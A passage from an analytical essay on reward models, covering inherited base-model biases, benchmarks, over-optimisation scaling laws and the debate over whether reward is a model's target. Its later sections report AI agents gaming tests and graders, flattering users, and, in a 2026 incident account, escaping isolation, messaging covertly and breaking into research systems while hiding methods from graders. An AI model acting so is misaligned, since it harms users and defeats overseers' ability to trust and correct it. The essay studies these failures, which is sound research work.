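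The same difference existed in the language models before they were trained as reward models. Llama was more likely to answer with agency words and Gemma with communion words, both in the instruction-following versions and in the earlier versions trained only to continue text.

The researchers then compared the two language models across their shared vocabulary by running the mathematics of RLHF backwards. Since RLHF moves a policy towards probabilities proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), for any two models, π₁ and π₂, there is a reward that would turn the first into the second:

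r(x, y) = β · log( π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x) ) + a constant for each prompt

On its own, this formula gives too much weight to meaningless fragments. If one model gives a fragment a probability of one in a trillion and the other one in a billion, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9, while a sensible answer whose probability rises from 10% to 60% gets only 1.8. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the fragment's score almost to zero and gives the sensible answer 0.63.

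With this correction, the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model scored "Freedom" highest and "Love" second from last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

To test whether human preference data would override this inheritance, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even with that much data, reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese family of language models, still differed from both the others. Another team's reward models kept a marked gap after more than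 630,000 comparisons, although their training method was designed to preserve some of what the base model learned.

These results complicate the hope that reward models can draw on concepts learned from human text. Pretraining supplies those concepts, but it also ranks them in a way nobody chose. A reward model's scores therefore partly reflect the choice of base model, including on questions where labellers gave no guidance. The results are not evidence of a dangerous error, since neither freedom nor love is a wrong answer.

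### When a value and a style go together

Suppose a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant could infer that the patient values explanations, or that they like family doctors. Either conclusion fits the choices so far, but the two lead to different recommendations when the patient needs a specialist.

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) turned this example into an experiment. They tested nine language models, not reward models, and did not train any of them. They showed each model 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user's choices in which a moral value always went with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always prefer a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that puts justice first. They then swapped the features and asked the model whether the user would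 choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that puts justice first.

The models chose the option with the user's value only 30% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. All nine scored below chance, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The number of examples made almost no difference, because every example contained the same coincidence. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the rate to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The rate also varied by value, with 51% for tradition and 42% for universalism.

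Ashkinaze and colleagues describe this as a worst case, since values and styles rarely coincide perfectly in real data. The examples don't show whether the user cares about harm or formality, so a model that predicts by style has made no logical mistake. The result with explicit instructions is more worrying, because the researchers had told the models which kind of pattern to follow. The models did well when told which value each option represented, so they mainly had trouble working out the value from the choices.

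The experiment is only indirect evidence about reward models. Reward models start from language models like the nine in the experiment, which included GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, so they may share the tendency to pick up whatever feature is easiest to detect. But training adjusts a reward model's weights using tens of thousands of comparisons, and in many of those the better answer has the less attractive style.

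### Changing the form of an answer

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models change their judgements when only the form of a question or answer changes. It covered 26 models, including a few general language models used as judges. Five of the ten changes added something to the prompt: emphasis, odd spacing around punctuation, typing errors, an irrelevant username or an irrelevant web link. The other five altered the answers by substituting synonyms, adding length, adding headings and lists, translating them into another language, or combining translation with extra length and structure.

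Their test measures confidence, which is the Bradley–Terry probability that a model gives to the better of two answers. For each pair, they subtract the model's confidence after the change from its confidence before. If the change has no systematic effect, a drop is as likely as a rise, so reversing the sign of any difference at random should not matter. They therefore reverse signs at random B times and count how many of these shuffled results, c, show an average drop at least as large, relative to its variability, as the real one. The probability of getting such a result by chance, or p-value, is estimated as

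p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

For example, if a tiny test had five pairs and confidence fell on all of them, chance alone would produce that result about 3% of the time, because only one of the 32 possible combinations of rises and falls is all falls. In a large test, even a trivial drop can be statistically significant, so the researchers also report the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Testing 26 models on ten changes makes 260 tests, and about 13 would fall below a 5% threshold by luck even if no change had any effect, so the researchers also apply a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms.

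Zang and colleagues report that 21 of the 26 models failed on general chat questions. Their results table shows at least one significant drop for 22 models, 15 of which had drops for changes to both prompts and answers. Changing answers usually did more damage than changing prompts. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety, where judgements are more subjective.

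A drop in confidence does not always change which answer scores higher. If the gap between two scores falls from 2 points to 1, confidence falls from 88% to 73%, but the better answer still has the higher score. Some drops may be reasonable, since even a good answer is of little use if it is in the wrong language. Replacing words with synonyms also significantly lowered the confidence of 20 models, which is harder to justify because the meaning should have stayed much the same.

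### Better scores on harder tests

Four models in the audit had no significant drops, but a stable reward model can still be inaccurate. One of the four, Starling-RM-34B, scores only 45.5% on the benchmark RewardBench 2 (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026, *Diffusion Reward Models*).

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are real people's requests that earlier tests had not used. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Other prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers. For these, the model should score every right answer above every wrong one and give the right answers similar scores.

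Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, reached 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising answers that stay on topic and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as writing an answer without the letter "u". *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (October 2026) reported 55.0% on precise instructions for a small rubric judge, against 41.9% for the best other model in its comparison. Malik and colleagues used short programs to check whether answers followed these instructions, so developers could use rule-based rewards for many such instructions.

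Reward models have improved faster on a test of style against substance. In the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, the correct answer is plain and the incorrect one is longer or more elaborately formatted. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists older reward models that score between 42% and 63%, the lowest of which did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A newer Skywork model trained on 40 million preference pairs scores 93.5%. Unlike the language models in the Deep Value Benchmark, a well-trained reward model can usually put substance ahead of style, at least for styles its developers know about.

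Three Skywork reward models appear in both benchmarks and in the audit by Zang and colleagues:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench, hard part | Significant drops in ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 86.5% | 6 |
| V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 70.1% | 2 |
| Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 75.3% | 42.1% | 0 |

The most accurate model had the most drops. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but one is plausible because a model that starts with little confidence in the better answer has little room to drop. The audit can therefore make a weak model look robust.

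High scores can also mislead because training data sometimes overlap with the test. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that the developers of an earlier Skywork model removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with prompts from the original RewardBench. The paper examined social bias in five reward models, including two that had once led the leaderboard, and concluded that better reward models are not always less biased.

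Accuracy is still useful. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, programming and other subjects. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. The correlation was much weaker when the reward models were used for reinforcement learning, particularly if the reward model and the policy came from different base models.

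### Training on a reward model's own failures

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a reward model to find its own mistakes. At each step of an answer written by a language model trained to give good answers, they choose from its most likely next words one that the reward model scores poorly, while trying to keep the text fluent. This can produce a good answer with a bad score. To find bad answers with good scores, they use a language model trained on reversed preferences and choose words that the reward model scores highly.

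They keep the new answers that reverse the correct ranking, add them to the training data with the right labels, and retrain the reward model. They do this for only 5% of the original comparisons. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data set, the number of training pairs rises from 42,537 to 46,790.

They then altered test answers by padding them, repeating harmful phrases, misspelling harmful words or putting them in capitals. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy than the original models, though they did slightly worse with capitals. On unaltered answers, retraining lowered accuracy from 63.28% to 62.69% on Anthropic's data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on a second data set. Each set had 512 test pairs, so the losses amount to about three and nine pairs.

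Wang and colleagues report that people agree with one another on only about 63% of the Anthropic comparisons, so an accuracy of 63% is better than it sounds. Their reward model produces a range of possible scores for each answer, and its scores split into more distinct clusters where people disagree more. A developer can use this to set aside the uncertain cases or score them cautiously, without training the several reward models that Leike and colleagues suggested.

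Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge limits to the repair. Their search finds examples of failure but not the causes, and it cannot find every failure, so they do not claim that the retrained model is robust in general. The repair also relies on the first language model's answers being good, which they checked with two other language models. They suggest further human labelling to improve reliability. The method can correct a reward model that has misapplied its labellers' preferences, but it will not reveal whether the labellers were wrong.

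### Common errors and unforeseen ones

Critics have good evidence from these experiments that reward models generalise badly in some respects. The evidence that the errors are unpredictable is weaker, because many of them follow a pattern.

The inherited preference for freedom or love is the clearest case of a predictable bias, since anyone who had measured the probabilities in Llama and Gemma could have predicted which way the reward models would lean before training them. Zang and colleagues describe the weaknesses they found as highly idiosyncratic, but 22 models lost significant confidence on at least one kind of altered input, and translation had this effect on all 22. A developer who knows this can test a new model on translated answers first.

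Training data also make reward models more predictable than their disagreements suggest. *PoEM* (2026) compared the leading Skywork model with five smaller ones trained on the same preferences. A weighted sum of the smaller models' scores explained 87% of the variation in the larger model's scores for different answers to the same prompt. Nine reward models from other groups explained only 55%. Developers could therefore train small models to roughly estimate how a large one will score answers. These figures are for ordinary answers, though, and the theorems about rare errors concern answers that such a comparison would almost never include.

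Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested more directly whether generalisation can be predicted, though also in language models rather than reward models. They trained four base models to follow single values from a set of 66 in Anthropic's constitution and measured the effect on the other values. One of their two training methods was direct preference optimisation, which learns from the same kind of comparisons as a reward model. They measured each effect as the share of the possible improvement, or of the possible decline, that training produced. If a model followed a second value in 60% of test situations before training and 80% afterwards, the effect is +0.5, because training produced half of the possible improvement. If the rate instead fell to 30%, the effect is −0.5.

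Before training, the researchers tried to predict these side effects from how similar the values were. Similarity between the values' written descriptions was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between a model's internal activations when it followed each value gave a correlation of 0.45, and the highest possible for this kind of prediction was 0.89. Examining the model therefore allows a useful but unreliable forecast of how training on one value will affect the rest, which a list of values alone does not. The internal similarities were much alike across the four base models, so measurements from one model may help predict side effects in another.

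The evidence supports a narrower claim than the critics' premise. Developers can anticipate several kinds of error from the base model, the preference data and tests of similar models, and can reduce some of them with more or better comparisons, but they cannot list the particular answers that a reward model will overrate. Researchers who knew all ten models' base models and leaderboard ranks would have had no reason to expect "Sports bra" at the top of one model's list. They found it only by scoring every item, which no one can do for answers of ordinary length.

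## What happens when a model is trained hard against a reward

Developers can measure how much damage a reward model's errors do as training continues, even though they can't list those errors in advance. Measuring it directly is expensive because people have to judge new answers from the policy at every stage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that expense by using a large reward model in place of the people.

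### The rise and fall of the true reward

The stand-in, which the researchers called the gold reward model, was a 6-billion-parameter network from the InstructGPT project. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Each small model was a proxy for the gold model, much as an ordinary reward model is a proxy for its labellers. The researchers optimised a policy against a proxy, usually without a KL penalty, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

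At first they had. Then the gold score levelled off and fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. For policies trained by reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, log is the natural logarithm, and the starting model's score is set to zero. The number α reflects how fast the true reward rises early on, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation lowers it.

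Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5. The true reward is 1 when d is 1, and it peaks at about 1.36 when d is about 2.7. It falls to 0.98 when d is 5 and to zero when d is about 7.4, at which point the trained model is no better than the one it started from. More training makes it worse. A developer who watched only the proxy's score would see it rise throughout.

The peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a small change in β can move it a long way. In the reinforcement learning experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α. If β fell from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the peak would move from 2.7 to 4.5 and the highest true reward would rise by about a third. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same comparisons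 did not.

Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The true reward again rose and then fell, along a slightly different curve. They chose a formula for this curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Over-optimisation can therefore be quite regular even when nobody can predict the individual errors that cause it.

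Contrary to the critics' expectations, the larger of two policies was no better at exploiting the proxy. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. However, Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and neither policy could deliberately manipulate a reward model. They warned that their curves might not hold for a policy that could.

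### Why the true reward falls

Random noise in the reward model would not make the true reward fall. Suppose a proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. On average, half of any increase in the proxy's score is real improvement and half is luck, so the true reward keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. Kwa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their theorem about light-tailed errors.

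Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers are usually better in the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping. The researchers had seen this in other InstructGPT experiments, where policies wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

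Over-optimisation also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, such as direct preference optimisation, and measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. The same formula fitted the results. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

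### How far more data can push the peak

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They proved that the average gain over the starting model cannot exceed

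σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A small K limits how selective the policy can be. A small M limits how many answers anyone knows anything about, and being more selective among unknown answers gains nothing.

With σ at 1, p at 1% and 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 7.6. A policy can gain at most 2 points when K is 2, and at most 3.9 when K is 7.6. Raising K above 7.6 does not raise the limit, and with a real reward model it risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

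They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, they measured the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling could reach with each number of comparisons, M. A curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. The plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the reward grows very slowly with more data, but the exact form of that growth remains uncertain. The pattern remained when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

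If the gain is proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take a trillion comparisons. Collecting a much larger data set once is therefore unlikely to remove over-optimisation. But the proof assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing how good the answers are, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection for later work. They also selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, so they did not test how far reinforcement learning could go wrong.

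### Penalties, ensembles and fresh comparisons

The KL penalty gave less protection in Gao and colleagues' experiment than its wide use suggests. At a given distance from the starting model, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score but no measurable improvement in true reward. A heavier penalty made the policy settle sooner, which had much the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that other training settings might give a different result.

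Either method can leave the policy near the peak if the developer knows where the peak is. Gao and colleagues could find it because they had the gold model. A developer needs another measure more reliable than the reward model, such as new human judgements of the policy's latest answers, and has to keep paying for it during training.

Ensembles, which combine several reward models, have reduced reward hacking in earlier studies, but Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that they do not eliminate it. Mistakes that all the members share remain hidden, and members that all start from Llama are likely to share the leanings they inherit from it. Members built on different language models should at least avoid that overlap.

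In theory, refreshing the reward model with new comparisons should help much more. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the training into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β · d · log(k) to the final true reward. In the earlier example, one run to d = 7.4 ended with a gain of zero, while four rounds covering the same total distance would end with a gain of about 5.1.

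Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment. The calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances covered in each round add up. It also fails for a very large number of rounds, where the formula predicts unlimited reward. They also could not measure the damage when the labels themselves differ from what people want, because in their setting the gold model was right by definition.

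### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI ran into that problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

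The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considered these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

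The checks before release did not stop it. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These are similar to the signal that had caused the problem, so a model that won approval by flattery would do well in the trial as well as in training. More ratings would not have helped, nor would a reward model that predicted them perfectly. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by something other than whether users had enjoyed the conversation.

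OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI could still undo the mistake, but not any impulsive decision a user had already made. It promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics are good.

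In a later case that was harder to foresee, ChatGPT began habitually mentioning goblins and gremlins, starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward meant for good answers happened to favour metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and that a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other responses.

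OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees noticed the model's tendency to mention goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. If the reward had favoured something less conspicuous, they might have taken much longer to notice.

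### Fixed checks and the return of learned judges

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on fixed checks because it feared the model would exploit a neural reward model. That decision makes sense given Gao and colleagues' curve. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution is equally accurate whether the reasoning was strange or ordinary, so the check stays reliable even if the policy moves far from its starting model.

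Most tasks have no such check, as Sun and van der Schaar point out, so DeepSeek went back to a learned judge for part of DeepSeek-V4's training. Models can fool such judges too. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists persuading a language-model judge among the known forms of reward hacking, alongside tampering with the grading software.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a neural reward model, but the model still cheated. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, working out an answer from nearby data or altering the functions that evaluate the work. R1-Zero had the highest rate of cheating, at 13.9%, and the lowest rate was 0%. Its reward may not be the only reason, since R1-Zero was an experiment in reinforcement learning alone and lacked the training in good conduct that commercial models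 receive.

Programming offers many such shortcuts. An agent whose code has to pass a set of tests can write the expected outputs directly into the program, or edit the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes an environment where both are easy and compares ways of detecting them. Extra tests that the agent had not seen added very little to detection. A language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases, so a learned judge can catch cheating that a fixed check misses. That finding is about detection, and a policy trained to satisfy the judge may still learn to get past it, as it might with any other reward.

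Models cheat even when they understand the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how models exploited bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When METR asked the models about such strategies, they disavowed them and showed that they knew users would not want them used. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) adds that agents sometimes reason explicitly about fooling the grader, and sometimes cheat even while mentioning in their reasoning that they were told not to.

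### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known case began in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off many of the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it relied on isolation from the internet to contain them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models got around the isolation, passed messages to one another through unauthorised channels, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for most of this activity.

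OpenAI identifies cheating as a main cause. The agents were looking for the answers to their test. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They carried on because they had read a public description of the test and inferred that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

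OpenAI found the same kind of behaviour in the reinforcement learning that had produced the research model, although the test itself involved no training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a previously unknown flaw in the testing setup, copied the original into its own submission and received a high reward. Training then reinforced what it had done. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during one of the training runs. OpenAI believes this may have made the model more inclined to use similar methods in the test.

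OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. New ones still appear as tasks become more complex and models more capable, and they can be hard to tell from legitimate solutions because an unexpected shortcut is sometimes what a developer wants. When Gao and colleagues compared two policies of different sizes, the larger one was no better at exploiting its reward. However, those policies could only write text, while an agent with tools can act on the system that scores it.

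The incident fits several of the critics' predictions, including Byrnes's claim that agents learn to avoid detection. Some agents tried to hide from the automated grader how they had got their answers. But the incident was far from a disaster. The attempts to alter records did not affect the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors read, and OpenAI found little sign that agents had tried to deceive human reviewers. Some agents recognised the activity as unethical and refused to join in. In a later test, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

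But OpenAI did not discover the break-in until July 19, about a week after it began. It was not monitoring the models' written reasoning during these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

### How often current models cheat

Later in 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking for models from many developers. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists much higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

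Differences this large suggest that developers have considerable control over the problem. OpenAI had increased its work on cheating after the Hugging Face incident, and its newest model then had the lowest rate, but the benchmark cannot establish that this work caused the low rate. It also cannot separate the effect of better rewards from that of other training. The scenarios cover only a small sample of the opportunities to cheat that an agent will meet.

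Gray Swan thinks developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that had 1,000 chances would cheat about eight times. Whether that matters depends on what the eight cases are and whether anyone notices. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. They often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so the monitoring that would have caught the Hugging Face agents may miss others.

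### Which failures come from learning the reward

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured is mainly a weakness of learned rewards, whose scores become less reliable as training changes the policy's answers. The goblins also point to a learned reward, since no programmer would write a rule that awards points for them. A fixed comparison with a known answer does not become less reliable in this way, and persuasive wording cannot raise the score.

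GPT-4o's flattery had a different source, the mistake of treating users' immediate approval as a measure of what was good for them. A program that simply counted thumbs-up ratings would have rewarded flattery too.

Copying the software library did not depend on a fault in a neural network either. A check that compared the submission with the original would have correctly reported a match, but it could not detect how the agent had produced that match, which is Byrnes's objection to behaviourist rewards. The legible reward function he prefers gives limited protection here, because a developer could have read every line of the check without noticing the flaw in the surrounding computer system.

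Rules are still easier to repair than reward models. A developer who finds a loophole in a test can close it and confirm that it is closed. Retraining a reward model on new examples may correct one error and introduce another. This favours fixed checks when a task has a clear answer and the agent cannot access the answer key or grading software.

The evidence therefore weakens the case against learned rewards in particular, but strengthens the case against relying on any single reward that a capable agent can influence. It also shows why developers cannot avoid the first problem by using rules instead. In response to the incident, OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for stopping when a task is broken. Nobody can write a fixed check for every improper method an agent might invent, so much of that assessment will have to come from a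 learned judge.

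## Does a flawed reward produce a model with flawed values?

Most of the dispute over reward models is about how accurately a reward can describe what people want. A third position is that a reward doesn't need to describe this accurately, because its role is to change the model during training. In this view, the model's values depend on which of its tendencies the reward strengthened. Training could then produce a well-behaved model even if the reward model didn't contain human values, and a flawed reward wouldn't necessarily give the model the same flaws.

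### The chisel and the statue

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made this case in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which grew out of conversations with another researcher, Quintin Pope. Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, a family that includes PPO. These methods adjust the policy directly, without using a learned model of the world to search for high-reward plans. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the policy's weights after each attempt by

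step size × reward × ∇ log π(action | situation)

The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. The reward only multiplies this change, and the policy does not need to receive the reward as an input.

Suppose a policy picks between two answers with equal probability, and a single weight, passed through the sigmoid function, sets the odds. With a step size of 0.5, a reward of 2 for the answer it picked raises that answer's probability to 62%, and a reward of 4 raises it to 73%. A reward model that mistakenly gives 4 instead of 2 therefore makes the change too large. Overrating an answer that the policy never writes has no effect on the policy, because the reward only scales updates for answers it writes. PPO adds a value function and limits the size of each change, but the reward plays much the same role.

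Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. He doesn't expect training to produce many of these. If a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin, the robot is processing information about trash and bins when the reward arrives, so the reward strengthens its tendency to deal with trash. The robot could seize the button once it is clever enough to understand what the button does. But it has never acted for the sake of the button. It can also predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that no longer tidies up, so if it cares about tidying, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

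Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest reward, but they assume very thorough exploration. Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, and that people's brains don't force them to cross the world to try cocaine. If he is right, real training may never produce the policies in Fluri and colleagues' proofs, which maximise a learned reward.

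In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner compares a reward to a chisel, which can shape a statue without looking like it. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the goal. He agrees with the critics that scoring procedures can be fooled, and is 95% confident that this is true of any such procedure for a real-world task. He concludes that developers should avoid building agents that aim for high scores. An agent that wants diamonds, for example, has no reason to look for plans that only appear to produce them.

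Pope's main evidence comes from people, including a woman whose doctors implanted an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. She found the stimulation pleasurable and spent whole days pressing the button that triggered it, neglecting her family and hygiene. Nobody would want the brain's reward system maximised like that, yet people with the same kind of reward system love their families, and some soldiers throw themselves on grenades to save their friends. Pope concludes that researchers should study how values form in people and try to arrange something similar in machines.

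Pope also rejects Yudkowsky's comparison between training and evolution. Evolution shaped the genome, which sets up the brain's learning process, but each person learns their values afresh, whereas training an AI changes the network that stores what it has learned. People like ice cream because eating it triggers their reward circuits, so Pope advises developers not to reward an AI for bad actions. He admits this isn't easy, particularly when developers don't know exactly what a learned reward function rewards. The quality of a reward model therefore still matters in the shaping view, at least for behaviour the policy tries.

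One weakness of the human evidence, as Byrnes argues, is that the brain's reward system responds to thoughts as well as actions, whereas a standard reward model scores only the answer. A commenter on Turner's *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* (2023) adds that people get many of their values from language and society, and only some from innate drives. That is more encouraging for language models, which learn from human text, than for agents that learn mostly from reward.

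### Planning and selection

The commenter also argues that planning against a learned reward is sometimes unavoidable. An agent that has nobody to imitate and can't practise a task enough has to imagine possible outcomes and choose the one the learned reward scores highest. Errors in the reward then directly affect the choice, even if the agent has never tried the plan.

AlphaZero combines a learned evaluator with a search through future moves. Turner denies that this makes reward AlphaZero's target, because the evaluator learned from past rewards and may give high scores to things that used to accompany them. One critic replied that a long enough search corrects the evaluator's mistakes and finds the moves that win. Critics also point out that a policy-gradient method could train a network that plans internally. Byrnes's warnings concern agents that plan, so Turner's original argument doesn't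 rebut them.

A different objection is that heavy training selects for whatever earns reward, and therefore for agents that want reward. Turner imagines an agent that gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, which is also the only red object around. Training would then select equally for wanting reward, wanting to reach the goal and wanting to reach red things. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a real case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. Although the reward was correct, the agent learned the wrong goal, which was to run to the right.

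*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) generalises the point. An agent might want reward, have a collection of habits for different situations, or pursue almost any long-term goal, and each of these could produce behaviour that training favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) nevertheless treats reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis, because the goal is simple and takes no extra reasoning to connect to reward. Turner allows that training on many different tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, since they would be useful in every task, while a habit such as picking up trash would help in only one.

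Turner's reply about the red object also works only while the reward matches the intended goal. If a programming task has faulty tests, a model that cares about correct code can fail them while a model that cares about passing tests succeeds, so training favours the second model. That is enough to teach a model a bad motive, though it doesn't prove that the model wants reward for its own sake.

When reward hacking became common in 2025, Turner replied that it did not refute his argument, because a model that games its tests may want to pass them without caring about the reward. Olli Järviniemi, who had praised Turner's original post in a review, still agreed that nobody should assume a trained model will optimise for reward. But he thought reward-seeking behaviour was very likely, citing an Anthropic model that hacked its unit tests. Whether a model wants the reward or only wants to pass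 the tests matters less to a user whose code it has broken than to someone predicting what it will do when there are no tests to pass.

### Cheating that spreads

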